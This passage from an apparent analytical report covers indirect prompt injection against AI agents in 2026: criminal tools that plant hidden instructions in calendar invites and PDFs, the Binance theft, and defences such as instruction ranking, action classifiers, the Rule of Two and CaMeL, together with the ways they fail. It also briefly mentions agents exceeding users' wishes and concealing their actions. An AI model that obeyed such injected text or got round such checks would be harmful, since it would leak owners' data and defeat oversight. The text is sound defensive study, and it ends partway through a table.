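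Google searched successive editions of Common Crawl and found a 32 per cent rise in malicious injections between November 2025 and February 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. Khodayari and colleagues point out that Google did not estimate how common the injections were. The rise could therefore be 32 cases or several thousand. Forcepoint found ten injections on live websites. Neither company saw evidence of sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, but Forcepoint thought that the same wording on several sites pointed to organised tools.

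The security company Check Point, which sells protection for AI systems, reports the steepest rise. According to Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026), the rate at which the company's software flagged long texts as malicious rose about fivefold between March and May, to nearly 1 per cent. The rate for short texts hardly changed. Check Point interprets this as a sign of indirect prompt injection, because instructions hidden in a document or web page arrive with a lot of other text, while a user who attacks a chatbot directly usually types something short.

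That reading is plausible, but a detection shows only that a classifier considered a piece of text malicious, not who wrote it, whether an agent with useful tools read it or whether the agent obeyed. A company's own security test or a long article about prompt injection could set off the detector. On GitHub, 97 per cent of the items that language models labelled as attacks turned out not to be real ones, even after several rounds of filtering. Check Point's software may be much more accurate, but its chart does not include an error rate.

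The percentage is hard to interpret. In its summary, Check Point Research describes it as a share of all observed prompts. If so, it could rise just because agents were processing more long documents, which Check Point says was happening. The chart covers five months and does not show the number of prompts behind each point. One per cent would also be 10,000 detections per million prompts, compared with 16 hidden messages of any kind per million items on GitHub, so the two figures evidently measure very different things.

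Criminals have begun to sell tools for these attacks. In July 2026 the email security company Proofpoint described tools offered on closed criminal forums, with subscriptions starting at about $150 a month. According to Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground*, the tools produce emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages with hidden instructions. One tool generated an invitation that appears in the victim's calendar even if the victim hasn't accepted it. The invitation contains instructions for an AI assistant to upload financial data to the attacker and then delete the instructions.

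Proofpoint calls these techniques experimental. One PDF contained an instruction to send out every spreadsheet, but in a part of the file that an agent might never read. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) brought the tools to wider notice in August, but it cites Proofpoint's research, so it is not independent evidence.

An advertisement also doesn't prove that a product works. According to Check Point Research, an earlier criminal market for chatbots without safety rules grew and then declined as buyers found the products technically weak. A breach of one such service, WormGPT, exposed the details of more than 19,000 paying customers, so criminals will evidently pay even for poor AI tools.

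Proofpoint cites one injection that scammers had already used, reported in Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*. The scammers hid prompts in the code of a fraudulent web page so that AI systems that review advertisements would approve it.

### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026 thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. The attack involved one of the company's own AI tools, but the order of events makes it doubtful that a hijacked agent caused the loss. If one did, it would be the first enormous loss of that kind.

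The operation began in June, according to *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (AsiaOne, 2026), a Reuters report based on Binance's own account. The attackers compromised two software engineers' computers through a fake job interview and software hidden in an advertisement, and later used a third engineer's computer to drain the funds. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) also lists a tampered developer tool among their methods.

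The attackers used the AI tool to reach the systems that controlled the exchange's wallets, according to Radar Digital's *Binance details US$ 6.34 billion attack and fake interview* (2026). None of these steps requires prompt injection, because someone who controls an engineer's computer can give an AI tool instructions as that engineer, much as the Nx malware did with coding agents on its victims' machines.

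If the tool could reach wallet systems that the compromised engineers could not, it was a confused deputy, and without it the attackers would have needed another way into those systems to commit the theft. If the engineers already had that access, the tool mainly saved the attackers time.

The size of the loss also had other causes. Unauthorised withdrawals continued for nearly four hours, and a strict limit on withdrawals would have reduced the damage however the attackers had reached the wallets. Radar Digital puts the amount blocked at $2.85 billion. Binance's co-chief executive said that the company had replenished 98 per cent of the affected assets (Slashdot, *Binance Says Hackers Used Fake Job Interviews, AI Tool*, 2026). This protects customers but does not undo the theft. The company also rebuilt systems and withdrew the affected engineers' credentials, as any company would after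 an ordinary break-in (Cabral, *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used*, 2026).

The tool was one part of a months-long intrusion that began when attackers deceived people, so the whole $6.3 billion cannot be attributed to a hijacked agent.

Other incidents are more clearly connected to agents but have no comparable financial figure. A hidden instruction led a coding agent to publish company credentials, and Roblox is a named victim. The cost of such a leak depends on whether anyone used the credentials before the company replaced them. The malicious release of Cline only installed a harmless program. The Nx malware stole valid credentials, but it collected some of them without an agent's help.

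### Easier methods or unseen successes

One main explanation for the small number of confirmed losses is that criminals have easier ways to make money. Proofpoint suspects that attackers have had little reason to change their methods because deceiving people still works so well. The Binance thieves, for example, started with a fake job interview. Unlike a fraudulent email to a person, an injected email works only if the recipient uses an agent, the model follows the injected instructions and the agent has a tool worth exploiting. If the attack fails, the attacker may not learn why.

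The other explanation is that attacks succeed unnoticed. Attackers can tell an agent to conceal its actions, as EchoLeak's designers did, and a poisoned memory may do harm weeks after the original text is gone. Project owners also seem slow to remove even the attacks that anyone could find. When Nakibly and Babo checked again on 10 November, 34 of the 43 attacks were still online and intact. Seven had disappeared because the attacker's own projects no longer existed, and only one targeted project had removed the text. Some maintainers had closed the malicious reports, but an agent can still read a closed report.

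Check Point Research studied intrusions in which criminals used their own AI agents to break into organisations. In most of them, the attackers' mistakes or the AI provider's monitoring revealed AI's role, which the victims had not detected. An organisation whose own agent is hijacked has similar trouble proving it, because the agent acts through its owner's account and its actions look like the owner's.

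The first explanation fits theft of money better. Missing funds usually come to light, and a wave of fraudulent payments by office assistants would by now have produced complaints from customers and banks. It also fits the GitHub attacks, many of which look like experiments. Document theft is harder to notice because the originals stay in place. If a competitor used an injected email to copy a discount sheet, the sales manager might notice nothing, and the email would be in a private mailbox that researchers can't search. Low counts from public pages are therefore weak evidence about unnoticed data theft. The companies that run office assistants could measure it better by comparing the outside text an agent read with the tool calls that followed.

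## Defences and what each can guarantee

Some defences against prompt injection make a hijacking less likely, and others limit what a hijacked agent can do. Training a model to ignore instructions in the emails it reads lowers the attacker's chances, but nobody can tell in advance which wording will still work. Removing a tool limits the damage. If a sales manager's assistant has no tool for sending email, the model is as easy to fool as before, but no wording can make it email a discount sheet to an attacker.

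Such a limit is a guarantee only if the software that enforces it has no flaws and the owner has set it correctly. Lahav's escape from Copilot's sandbox shows that the software can fail. Programmers can find and repair such a flaw, but nobody knows how to stop a model from following persuasive text.

### Training models to rank instructions

AI companies train their models to rank instructions by source. OpenAI ranks system messages highest, followed by developer messages, user messages and tool results. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe et al., 2026) defines the ranking as a rule for narrowing down the possible responses. The model should choose a response that the higher-ranked instructions allow and that also satisfies the next source's instructions. If no such response exists, the instructions conflict, and the model should ignore the lower-ranked source and choose from the responses that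 the higher-ranked instructions allow.

This rule settles conflicts between instructions, but an injected instruction may not conflict with any other. For example, a customer's request for the discount sheet is compatible with the manager's instruction to answer customers. Taken literally, the rule would let the assistant comply unless someone of higher rank had forbidden it. Models therefore also have to learn that text in a tool result is usually not an instruction.

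Guo and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-5-Mini using an attacking model. The attacker wrote a low-ranked message, tried it on the current version of GPT-5-Mini and revised it. A short program then checked whether the response obeyed the higher-ranked instruction, for example by searching the response for a secret number. After training, GPT-5-Mini followed the ranking in 94.1 per cent of cases on average across 16 tests, up from 84.1 per cent. Against people who adapted their attacks, the figure rose from 63.8 to 88.2 per cent, so the model still failed about one time in eight.

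Such training can also teach a model to refuse anything that looks suspicious. To prevent this, the researchers included harmless requests that resembled forbidden ones and counted a refusal as a failure. The trained model handled all of these correctly, up from 79 per cent before training. But it did slightly worse in ordinary conversation, where its answers beat those of an older OpenAI model 66 per cent of the time, down from 71 per cent.

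Anthropic trains Claude in a similar way, placing injections in simulated web pages and rewarding the model for refusing to follow them. This training does not make the ranking reliable. According to *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026), a trained model can still give too much weight internally to a lower-ranked request. This fits Ye and colleagues' finding that models represent text partly by what it resembles, whatever its label.

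### Marking untrusted text

A developer who cannot retrain the model can change how the harness presents outside text. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes several techniques. Spotlighting marks or encodes the text to make its origin clearer to the model, for instance by inserting a special character between the words of an email. Sandwich prompting repeats the user's request after the outside text, so that an injected instruction is not the last one in the context. Filters delete anything that looks like an instruction before the model receives the text.

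Marking adds almost no overhead, but it works only if the model responds to the marks. An attacker can also imitate some marks, as Invariant Labs did when it disguised a WhatsApp message as part of the surrounding data format. A filter that removes instructions removes too much. For example, the sales manager's assistant needs to read "Please deliver to the back gate", which is also an instruction.

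### Classifiers that screen inputs and actions

A classifier can check what an agent reads, what it does, or both. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system that does both. If the classifier that checks tool results flags one as a likely hijacking attempt, the harness adds a warning and still passes the text to the model. A false alarm therefore does little harm, but the model can disregard a correct warning.

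The other classifier is a language model that checks tool calls before they run. It receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic withholds tool results so that injected text cannot reach the classifier, and the agent's explanations so that a hijacked agent cannot use them to persuade the classifier.

This second check has a quick stage, which is biased towards blocking, and a slower stage, which reasons about whatever the quick stage flags. Anthropic tested both stages on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees and on two sets of dangerous actions.

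| | Quick stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless calls blocked | 8.5 per cent | 0.4 per cent |
| Missed: 52 real cases in which Claude exceeded the user's wishes | 6.6 per cent | 17 per cent |
| Missed: 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 1.8 per cent | 5.7 per cent |

The slower stage spares users hundreds of interruptions per 10,000 calls but lets more dangerous actions through. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. The 52 real cases were accidents, not attacks, and are too few to give a precise rate.

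After a blocked call, the session continues and Claude receives the reason for the refusal so it can try another approach. The harness involves the user only after three refusals in a row or twenty in total. If every blocked call ended the session, even a false-alarm rate of 0.4 per cent would seriously disrupt long tasks.

Classifiers have trouble detecting attacks that resemble the assigned task. Suppose the manager asks for replies to her customers and the assistant sends one of them a file. A classifier without access to the customer's email can't detect whether the email contained an instruction to send it. One that processes the email can be evaded by its wording, as Microsoft's was when EchoLeak's designers addressed their instructions to a human reader. Results also depend heavily on the classifier. In tests of Claude Opus 4.5 in the browser, Anthropic's original safeguards reduced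 the attack success rate only from 8.0 to 7.6 per cent, while a later version reduced it to 1.4 per cent.

### Human approval and its automation

A harness can hold a tool call until a person approves it. The pause happens every time, but it protects the owner only if the person reads the request.

Most people seem to stop reading permission requests. Users of Claude Code approve 97 per cent of them, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are harmless, so that figure alone does not prove carelessness. To test for it, the company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command, and 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. About 17 per cent refused when the command appeared early in a session, compared with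 about 5 per cent when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

The testers worked in a test environment with nothing of their own at risk, so they may have been less careful than developers at their own computers. But real developers often avoid being asked for approval. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks, and about half of the active command-line users have written rules that approve some commands automatically.

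Approval probably works better when it is rare and concerns something substantial. Users rejected 39 per cent of the plans Claude submitted for approval, compared with 3 per cent of individual requests. Some of those rejections must have been about programming rather than security, but users had evidently read the plans. A request to send a file to an unfamiliar address has a fair chance of getting the same attention if it appears only once a week and shows the full address and contents.

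Anthropic has largely handed the decision to its classifier. On 14 August 2026 auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans, and in October it announced the same change for most of its other apps. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a comparable mode called Auto-review. In the experiment with the testers, Anthropic's classifier blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands, including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers stopped only 6 that the classifier had allowed.

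These results come from the company that sells the product, and the commands were obviously dangerous, not disguised to get past a classifier. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, made synthetic attacks that were harder to spot. The classifier missed 12 per cent of them at first and 7 per cent after Anthropic improved it. An automated approver is thus a good replacement for a person who approves requests without checking them, but Anthropic does not consider it a replacement for careful review of high-stakes changes. In *Auto mode for Claude Code*, Anthropic also recommends using the feature in an isolated environment, because the classifier may let risky actions through when the user's intent is unclear.

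### Limits on access, time, place and traffic

Least privilege is the rule that a program gets only the access its task needs. The sales manager's assistant inherits all her permissions, but a separate account could open only the delivery schedule and the customers' messages. If an injected email then asked for the discount sheet, the file server would deny access even if the model followed the instruction. In its security advice for companies, OpenAI writes that access controls "must remain effective when agents are mistaken or misaligned". The drawback is that somebody has to work out in advance what each task needs, and the assistant fails when a customer asks about something else.

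Short-lived credentials expire after minutes or hours. The key that LiteLLM's staff leaked in May 2026 still worked when an attacker used it in October; a key with a one-hour lifetime would have expired by then. Short lifetimes do not restrain an agent while it is being hijacked, because its credentials are still valid then.

Isolated execution runs an agent's commands in a sandbox, separate from the rest of the computer. Many products leave sandboxing switched off. According to Sophos, a security company, OpenClaw can run each session's tool calls in a separate container, but users have to opt in, and its documentation describes the container as "not a perfect security boundary". Anthropic, whose Claude Code includes a sandbox, calls the approach safe but laborious, because each new capability has to be configured and anything that needs the network breaks the isolation. A sandbox adds little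 protection for the office assistant, because the assistant's dangerous actions go through the company's mail server, which is outside any sandbox.

Limits on outgoing traffic let an agent contact only approved destinations. They stop the simplest data thefts but not those that pass through an approved service. EchoLeak sent data out through Microsoft Teams and SearchLeak through Bing, while Meged encoded a secret in download counts on Hugging Face. An owner who approves a website therefore has to consider what strangers can publish or observe there.

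### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published in October of that year, turns the lethal trifecta into a design rule. It allows an agent to have at most two of these properties within a session:

- **A:** it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it changes state or communicates externally.

An agent that needs all three properties must not work autonomously and requires human approval or another reliable check. Property C is broader than the trifecta's third element because it includes changes of state, such as deleting a file, so the rule also covers some harm that involves no theft.

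The sales manager's assistant has all three properties, and Meta's email example suggests three ways to bring it within the rule. If it reads only mail from trusted senders (keeping B and C), it can no longer answer new customers, and a known customer can still attack it. If it has no sensitive access (keeping A and C), it can answer questions about delivery dates, provided that each customer's email opens a fresh session with access to that customer's orders alone. A malicious customer could then obtain only what they were already entitled to see. This option takes the most work to build, but it would let the assistant send routine replies unattended.

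The third way is to keep the reading and the private data (A and B) but restrict sending to trusted recipients or to drafts that a person has checked. A list of trusted recipients does not help much, because the attacker may be a customer and so be on the list. Checking drafts does help, and five replies a morning are few enough to read properly. At a hundred a day, the manager would probably approve them by habit, and the assistant would formally comply with the rule but the check would give little protection.

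An agent can also switch from one pair of properties to another during a session. In Meta's example, an agent first searches the internet, then permanently loses the ability to communicate externally before it opens internal systems. Any instruction it picked up on the web is still in its context, but the agent can no longer send anything out.

Meta warns that the rule does not prevent an agent's own mistakes or false statements in its answers. The attacks that made Gemini and Copilot show a fraudster's bank details would be possible against an assistant with only properties A and B.

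### CaMeL: a plan that outside text cannot change

Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), at Google DeepMind and elsewhere, designed CaMeL ("capabilities for machine learning") so that an agent can read untrusted text without letting that text determine its actions. CaMeL builds on the dual-LLM pattern, proposed by Willison in 2023, in which one model plans and another reads. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks the agent to find Bob's address in the last email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting.

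1. The planning model receives the request and the descriptions of the tools, but no email. It writes a short program that fetches the last email, has the reading model extract Bob's address, and sends the reminder to that address.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the first line. It stores the email in a variable and tags it as coming from outside. The planning model never receives the contents.
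3. The interpreter gives the email to the reading model, which has no tools and must reply with an email address. If hidden text in the email says to forward the whole mailbox, the reading model has no means of doing so.
4. The hidden text may still trick the reading model into returning the attacker's address instead of Bob's. The interpreter tags whatever comes back as derived from the email.
5. Before it sends the reminder, the interpreter checks a policy, which in this case permits mail only to trusted recipients. If the address is a known one, the message goes out. Otherwise the interpreter asks the user.

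Willison's original pattern had no equivalent of the last step, so the reminder would have gone to the attacker. He credits Debenedetti and colleagues with finding this flaw.

CaMeL offers two separate protections. First, injected text cannot add a step to the program, because the planning model finishes writing it before anyone opens the email. Second, the tags and policies control which values the program can pass to its tools. Computer scientists call tracking values this way information-flow control, and developed it decades before language models.

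The tags follow simple arithmetic. Anything derived from an untrusted value is untrusted. If each document carries a list of the people allowed to read it, only people on every list may read a text derived from several documents. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, give the example of one document that A, B and C may read and another for B, C and D:

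{A, B, C} ∩ {B, C, D} = {B, C}

Suppose only the manager and her finance department may read the discount sheet, while the manager and one customer may read an email. A summary of both could go to the manager but not to the customer. The interpreter would enforce this without checking whether the email looked suspicious.

### What CaMeL costs

Several teams have rerun CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 simulated office, banking, messaging and travel tasks. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports one rerun in which none of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 tasks without an attack. The paper's own system, also called SecureClaw, completed 59.

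In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) separated the loss of usefulness caused by CaMeL's planning design from the loss caused by its policies. With GPT-5.2, CaMeL completed 66.7 per cent of the banking tasks with its policy checks off and 37.5 per cent with them on. There are only 16 such tasks, each run three times, so the margins of error are above 20 percentage points. The policies still appear to cause much of the loss, because they forbid actions that some tasks require.

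Peters-Gill and colleagues compared CaMeL with no defence on 112 professional tasks that several cooperating agents carried out. They used no policies, so they measured only the effect of planning in advance. With CaMeL, the completion rate was 21.6 percentage points lower on average across five models, but 13.4 points lower for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Stronger models write better plans for data they have not seen, so the loss from planning in advance may keep shrinking as models improve.

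On a version of AgentDojo for cooperating agents, attacks succeeded 12.9 per cent of the time without CaMeL and 0.2 per cent with it. Nearly all of that reduction came from older models. No attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL, which reflects the age of the attacks more than the model's resistance to them. A benchmark of this kind can show the drawbacks of a guarantee but not its main benefit, which is protection against attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

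CaMeL also uses more computation. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) measured 2.82 times as much input text and 2.73 times as much output text for the median AgentDojo task with GPT-4o.

Benchmarks usually compare defended agents with an undefended agent that takes every risky action without asking. Kolluri and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, object that real products stop for approval before such actions, so they count how many approvals an agent needs. An agent with information-flow control has to ask only when it cannot show that an action complies with the policy. Even a simple version of this defence needed up to 1.5 times fewer approvals than an ordinary agent, with no loss in completed tasks.

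### What CaMeL does not cover

CaMeL does not check whether content is true. If a customer's email contains a false delivery address, the reading model will copy it unchanged, and it will appear in the manager's summary. Garby and colleagues describe a banking task in which the user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a text file. An attacker who replaces the bill gets paid, because the agent is following the user's request. The same attack succeeded against CaMeL in Debenedetti and colleagues' own tests, and they do not count it among the attacks that CaMeL is meant to stop.

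False content can also steer the agent's plan, which often contains branches such as "if a cookie notice appears, click to close it". In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement, and the agent clicked it and went to the attacker's site. In this attack, which they call branch steering, the attacker cannot add an action but can choose among those already in the plan, so a plan with many branches gives the attacker more options.

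Some tasks cannot be planned in advance. When the manager tells her assistant to handle whatever her team needs, the steps depend on emails that the planning model has not read. Garby and colleagues found that when the task was to follow the instructions in a file, the planning model sometimes wrote a program with a branch for every tool. The author of the file could then choose any of those tools, and with the policy checks off, two attacks succeeded that the design should have made impossible. Wang and colleagues tested eight defences of various kinds on tasks that depend on what the agent reads. None combined trustworthy protection, usefulness and speed, and some achieved security mainly by refusing early.

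Protection can also fail when one agent passes a task to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues set up three agents, each with its own CaMeL, and asked them to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague. The first two agents handled an injected instruction in the applicant database as data, so it did no harm. The coordinating agent then pasted the summary into its request to the third agent, whose planning model treated the whole request as coming from its user and added a step that emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

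The tracking can be incomplete. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) shows that tags are insufficient for some plans if they follow values but not the choice of branch. CaMeL has a strict mode that tracks those choices too, but Garby and colleagues still found a leak. CaMeL marks a variable as secret when a line that depends on a secret changes it. If the line does not run because its condition is not met, the variable keeps its public tag, even though its unchanged value also reveals the secret.

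Finally, somebody has to write and update the policies. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, says he struggles with such rules himself. If the policies are too strict, the user gets so many approval requests that they go back to approving them by habit.

### What changed in 2026

Most of the year's follow-up work tries to recover usefulness without giving up the guarantee. Kolluri and colleagues tell the planning model which policies apply, so it can avoid breaking them. Their agent, Prudentia, can also ask the user to vouch for a piece of data instead of approving each action. For an email with ten things to do, this means one question instead of ten. Compared with FIDES, an earlier Microsoft design, Prudentia completed up to 9 per cent more tasks without any human help and needed up to 1.9 times fewer approvals. However, a wrong answer to that one question can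 do more harm, because if the user vouches for an email that contains a hidden instruction, the agent treats the instruction as trusted.

In many designs, an agent that has read one untrusted page loses permission to take sensitive actions for the rest of the session. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by starting a temporary copy of the agent to read the page. The copy can return only an answer in a fixed form, such as one item from a list, and the original agent keeps its permissions. In 1,320 protected test runs, no attack succeeded, and the system completed between 64.2 and 91 per cent of tasks. A hijacked copy can still pick a false item from the list.

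Garby and colleagues built an agent called Randori, in which the model tests its program on made-up data before the program runs on the real account. It can also declare in advance that certain outside data may influence a payment. With its checks always on, Randori completed 75 per cent of the banking tasks with GPT-5.2, twice the share that CaMeL completed with policies. Across three models, it resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks, and both failures involved the replaced bill. The researchers also had a computer check the proof that their interpreter tracks information correctly, which rules out leaks like the one in CaMeL. The proof does not cover a declaration that lets the wrong data through.

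For cooperating agents, Peters-Gill and colleagues split each request into an instruction and a separate set of values that the receiving planner cannot read. The interpreter rejects any instruction that contains tool output. This stopped the remaining attacks, but the task completion rate was 3.2 percentage points lower than with ordinary CaMeL.

Protecting agents that operate a screen still greatly reduces their performance, because the planner has to plan for pop-ups and page layouts it cannot see. Foerster and colleagues preserved up to 57 per cent of a commercial model's performance when it had five attempts at each task. With one attempt, the figure was 28 per cent.

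### Controls on the supply chain

The defences so far assume that the owner's tools are safe. CaMeL's planning model reads tool descriptions, so a poisoned description could shape the plan. *SPA* (2026) describes ACE, a design in which the planner works with abstract abilities, such as "send a message", and never receives the descriptions of the installed tools. This would have stopped the fact-of-the-day tool from redirecting WhatsApp messages, but it would not stop malicious code inside a tool, which calls for controls on what people install.

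With **fixed versions**, a project specifies the exact version of each component and changes it only on purpose. Users who had done this before the attacks would not have automatically received the malicious updates of postmark-mcp, Nx, Cline or LiteLLM. Waiting a week before adopting any new release would also have protected users of Nx, Cline and LiteLLM, because maintainers or registries removed the bad versions within hours. Similarly, the WhatsApp demonstration would have failed at its second step if the agent's software had stored the approved tool description and compared it with the current one at each start. But fixed versions don't protect against components that are malicious from the beginning, like the ClawHavoc skills, and they delay security patches.

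**Signatures.** The Nx and LiteLLM attacks showed that checking a signature or signed build record can expose a file that did not come from the official build process, but not malware that the process itself released. Such a check would therefore not have caught the malicious Amazon Q release.

**An inventory of components.** A list of every package, connector and skill in use helps an organisation respond to an attack but does not block it. The organisation can find out within minutes whether it has installed LiteLLM, which often comes unnoticed with other software, and which credentials to replace. After the Paperclip campaign, companies with such a list would have known which computers to treat as compromised.

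**Trial runs in isolation.** Zenity Labs found the Paperclip skills by running them in isolation. A trial would probably also have revealed that the Nx script searched for secrets, and anyone who sent a test email through postmark-mcp and inspected the outgoing message would have seen the extra recipient. A component can pass a trial and turn malicious in a later version, so each new version needs another trial.

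Agents that install software need a separate rule for installation. By default, Claude Code's auto mode lets the agent install packages the project already lists, and it has a rule against running code copied from outside projects. A similar rule, if it worked, would have stopped the bug-report agent in Khan's attack on Cline from installing the supposed helper package. It would also block many packages with invented names, though a listed package can itself be compromised, as Nx was.

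### The defences compared

| Defence | What it stops | Probable or guaranteed | Cost in usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training to rank instructions | Many injections, especially those that contradict the owner | Probable | Slightly worse ordinary answers, some needless refusals |
| Marking untrusted text | Simple injections | Probable | Almost none |
| Classifiers on inputs | Text that resembles known attacks | Probable | Occasional false warnings |
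| Classifiers on actions | Actions that do not fit the user's request | Probable | A few harmless actions blocked |
| Human approval | Actions that look wrong to an attentive person | Probable | Interruptions, and less attention as they add up |
| Least privilege | Use of any access the agent lacks | Guaranteed if the permissions are right | Failure at tasks nobody foresaw |
| Short-lived credentials | Use of stolen keys after they expire | Guaranteed after expiry | Little, once a system issues them |
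| Isolated execution | Damage outside the sandbox | Guaranteed unless the sandbox has a flaw | Set-up work, trouble with network tasks |
| Limits on outgoing traffic | Direct transfers to unapproved destinations | Guaranteed, but not against relays through approved ones | Some useful sites out of reach |
| Rule of Two | Attacks that need all three properties | Guaranteed if software removes one; probable if a person approves | One ability lost or supervised |
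| CaMeL with policies | New actions, and data flows the policies forbid | Guaranteed if the tracking and policies are right | Many tasks fail or need approval |
| Fixed versions | Malicious updates to installed components | Guaranteed until the owner updates | Later security repairs |
| Signatures | Releases from outside the official process | Guaranteed unless the attacker controls that process | Little |
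| Inventory of components | Nothing directly; it speeds up the response | Neither | Upkeep |
| Trial runs in isolation | Malicious behaviour that appears during the trial | Probable | Delay before each update |

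## What official guidance asks of organisations

Organisations deciding which of these defences they should have can consult three main sources, none of them binding: joint guidance from the security agencies of five countries, standards work at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and a list of risks from the security non-profit OWASP. European Union law does bind companies that deploy agents, but its requirements are much more general.

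### The joint guidance of May 2026

On 1 May 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) announced guidance it wrote with the US National Security Agency and the cyber security agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. The full text is the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026).

The agencies advise organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. They also suggest asking whether a repetitive task needs an agent, since a simpler tool may do it or the organisation may be able to drop the task.

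Taken literally, this advice would rule out the sales manager's assistant, which can open a confidential discount sheet, and most coding agents that run on a developer's own computer. But the agencies don't seem to expect organisations to follow it literally, since much of the document concerns agents with dangerous powers. For example, it recommends human approval before an agent resets a system or deletes critical records, which an agent restricted to low-risk tasks would never do. The document's conclusion is milder and probably closer to what the agencies want. It recommends that organisations start with low-risk tasks, extend access gradually and, until standards mature, put containment and reversibility ahead of efficiency.

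The guidance sorts risks into five categories, each with an invented scenario:

- **Privilege.** A procurement agent has broad access to finance systems and contracts. An attacker who compromises one of its minor tools can change contracts and approve payments, and the logs look normal because a trusted agent did it.
- **Design and configuration.** A customer-support agent checks permissions only at startup, so a compromised scheduling component can keep using an approval that should have lapsed.
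- **Behaviour.** A member of staff outside the IT group asks a maintenance agent to install a security patch and also "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the evidence because its permissions allow it.
- **Structural.** Several agents hand tasks to one another, and a malicious tool that one of them selects feeds instructions back to the rest.
- **Accountability.** Several agents together approve a payment that turns out to be wrong, and nobody can establish which of them caused the error.

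The agencies treat prompt injection as a weakness that agents inherit from language models, not as a separate category, and it could start most of these scenarios. The categories also cover accidents, such as an agent that disables security updates because its goal is to avoid restarts.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say that before deploying an agent, an organisation should model the threats, attack the agent in a sandbox, decide who is accountable for it and rehearse the response to a compromise. Each agent should have its own cryptographic identity and an entry in a registry, and systems should deny access to unregistered agents. Tools should come from an approved list that specifies versions.

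After deployment, the organisation should log tool use and changes in privileges, and prevent the agent from writing to those logs. A person should approve any action that could have serious consequences or be hard to reverse. The system's designers or operators should decide which actions need approval, because an agent that made that decision could exempt its own actions. In July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) published further advice, which again included live monitoring and a way to halt an agent.

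### NIST's unfinished standards

NIST is part of the US Department of Commerce and houses CAISI, the centre that helped analyse the March 2026 hacking competition. In January 2026 CAISI asked companies, academics and security specialists how they secure agents, according to NIST's *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems*. CDO Magazine reported that CAISI wanted concrete examples and case studies to help it assess vulnerabilities and develop ways to measure security.

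NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) followed in February. It promises voluntary guidelines, support for open protocols and research into how agents prove their identity. The research on identity has advanced furthest. NIST's concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), from the same month, asks what information an agent's identity should contain, whether that identity should expire when the task ends, and how to issue and revoke an agent's keys.

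These questions matter for the office assistant because the mail server records the assistant's messages as the manager's own. According to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*, the project would adapt existing standards such as OAuth so that an action could be traced to a particular agent and then to the person who delegated the authority.

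NIST has since published a summary of the comments it received and now takes feedback on a rolling basis (NIST, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*). (US agencies now often use "SI", short for "super intelligence", in place of "AI".) It has also published blog posts on the subject, including *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). In an earlier post in the series, drawn from public comments, NIST concedes that many of the problems have troubled identity management for decades.

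Two other projects could matter more to auditors. In the first, NIST is writing "overlays" that adapt SP 800-53, its large catalogue of security controls, to AI. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* defines an overlay as a fully specified set of controls with supplementary guidance. In August 2026, NIST still listed single agents and groups of agents only as proposed subjects. The second project, *Adversarial Machine Learning* by Hamin and four co-authors (2026), is a draft common vocabulary for attacks and countermeasures. It focuses on agents and is open for comment until 18 December, according to NIST (2026).

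A third document, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), lists ten voluntary practices for handling incidents, such as preserving evidence, shutting down the activity and notifying the government. It is mainly for organisations that train or test very capable agents, though it may also apply to those that deploy them. It does not cover hijacked agents, because it defines an incident as an action that neither the operator nor an adversary told the agent to take. A company could still follow most of the same steps after a hijacking.

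### OWASP's ten risks

OWASP released its *Top 10 for Agentic Applications* in December 2025. The descriptions and examples below come from *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) and *Agentic Security*, a presentation by Sotiropoulos (2026), one of the list's leaders.

| Risk | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Goal hijack | Outside text changes what the agent is trying to do | EchoLeak |
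| 2. Tool misuse | The agent uses a legitimate tool harmfully | The destructive prompt in Amazon Q |
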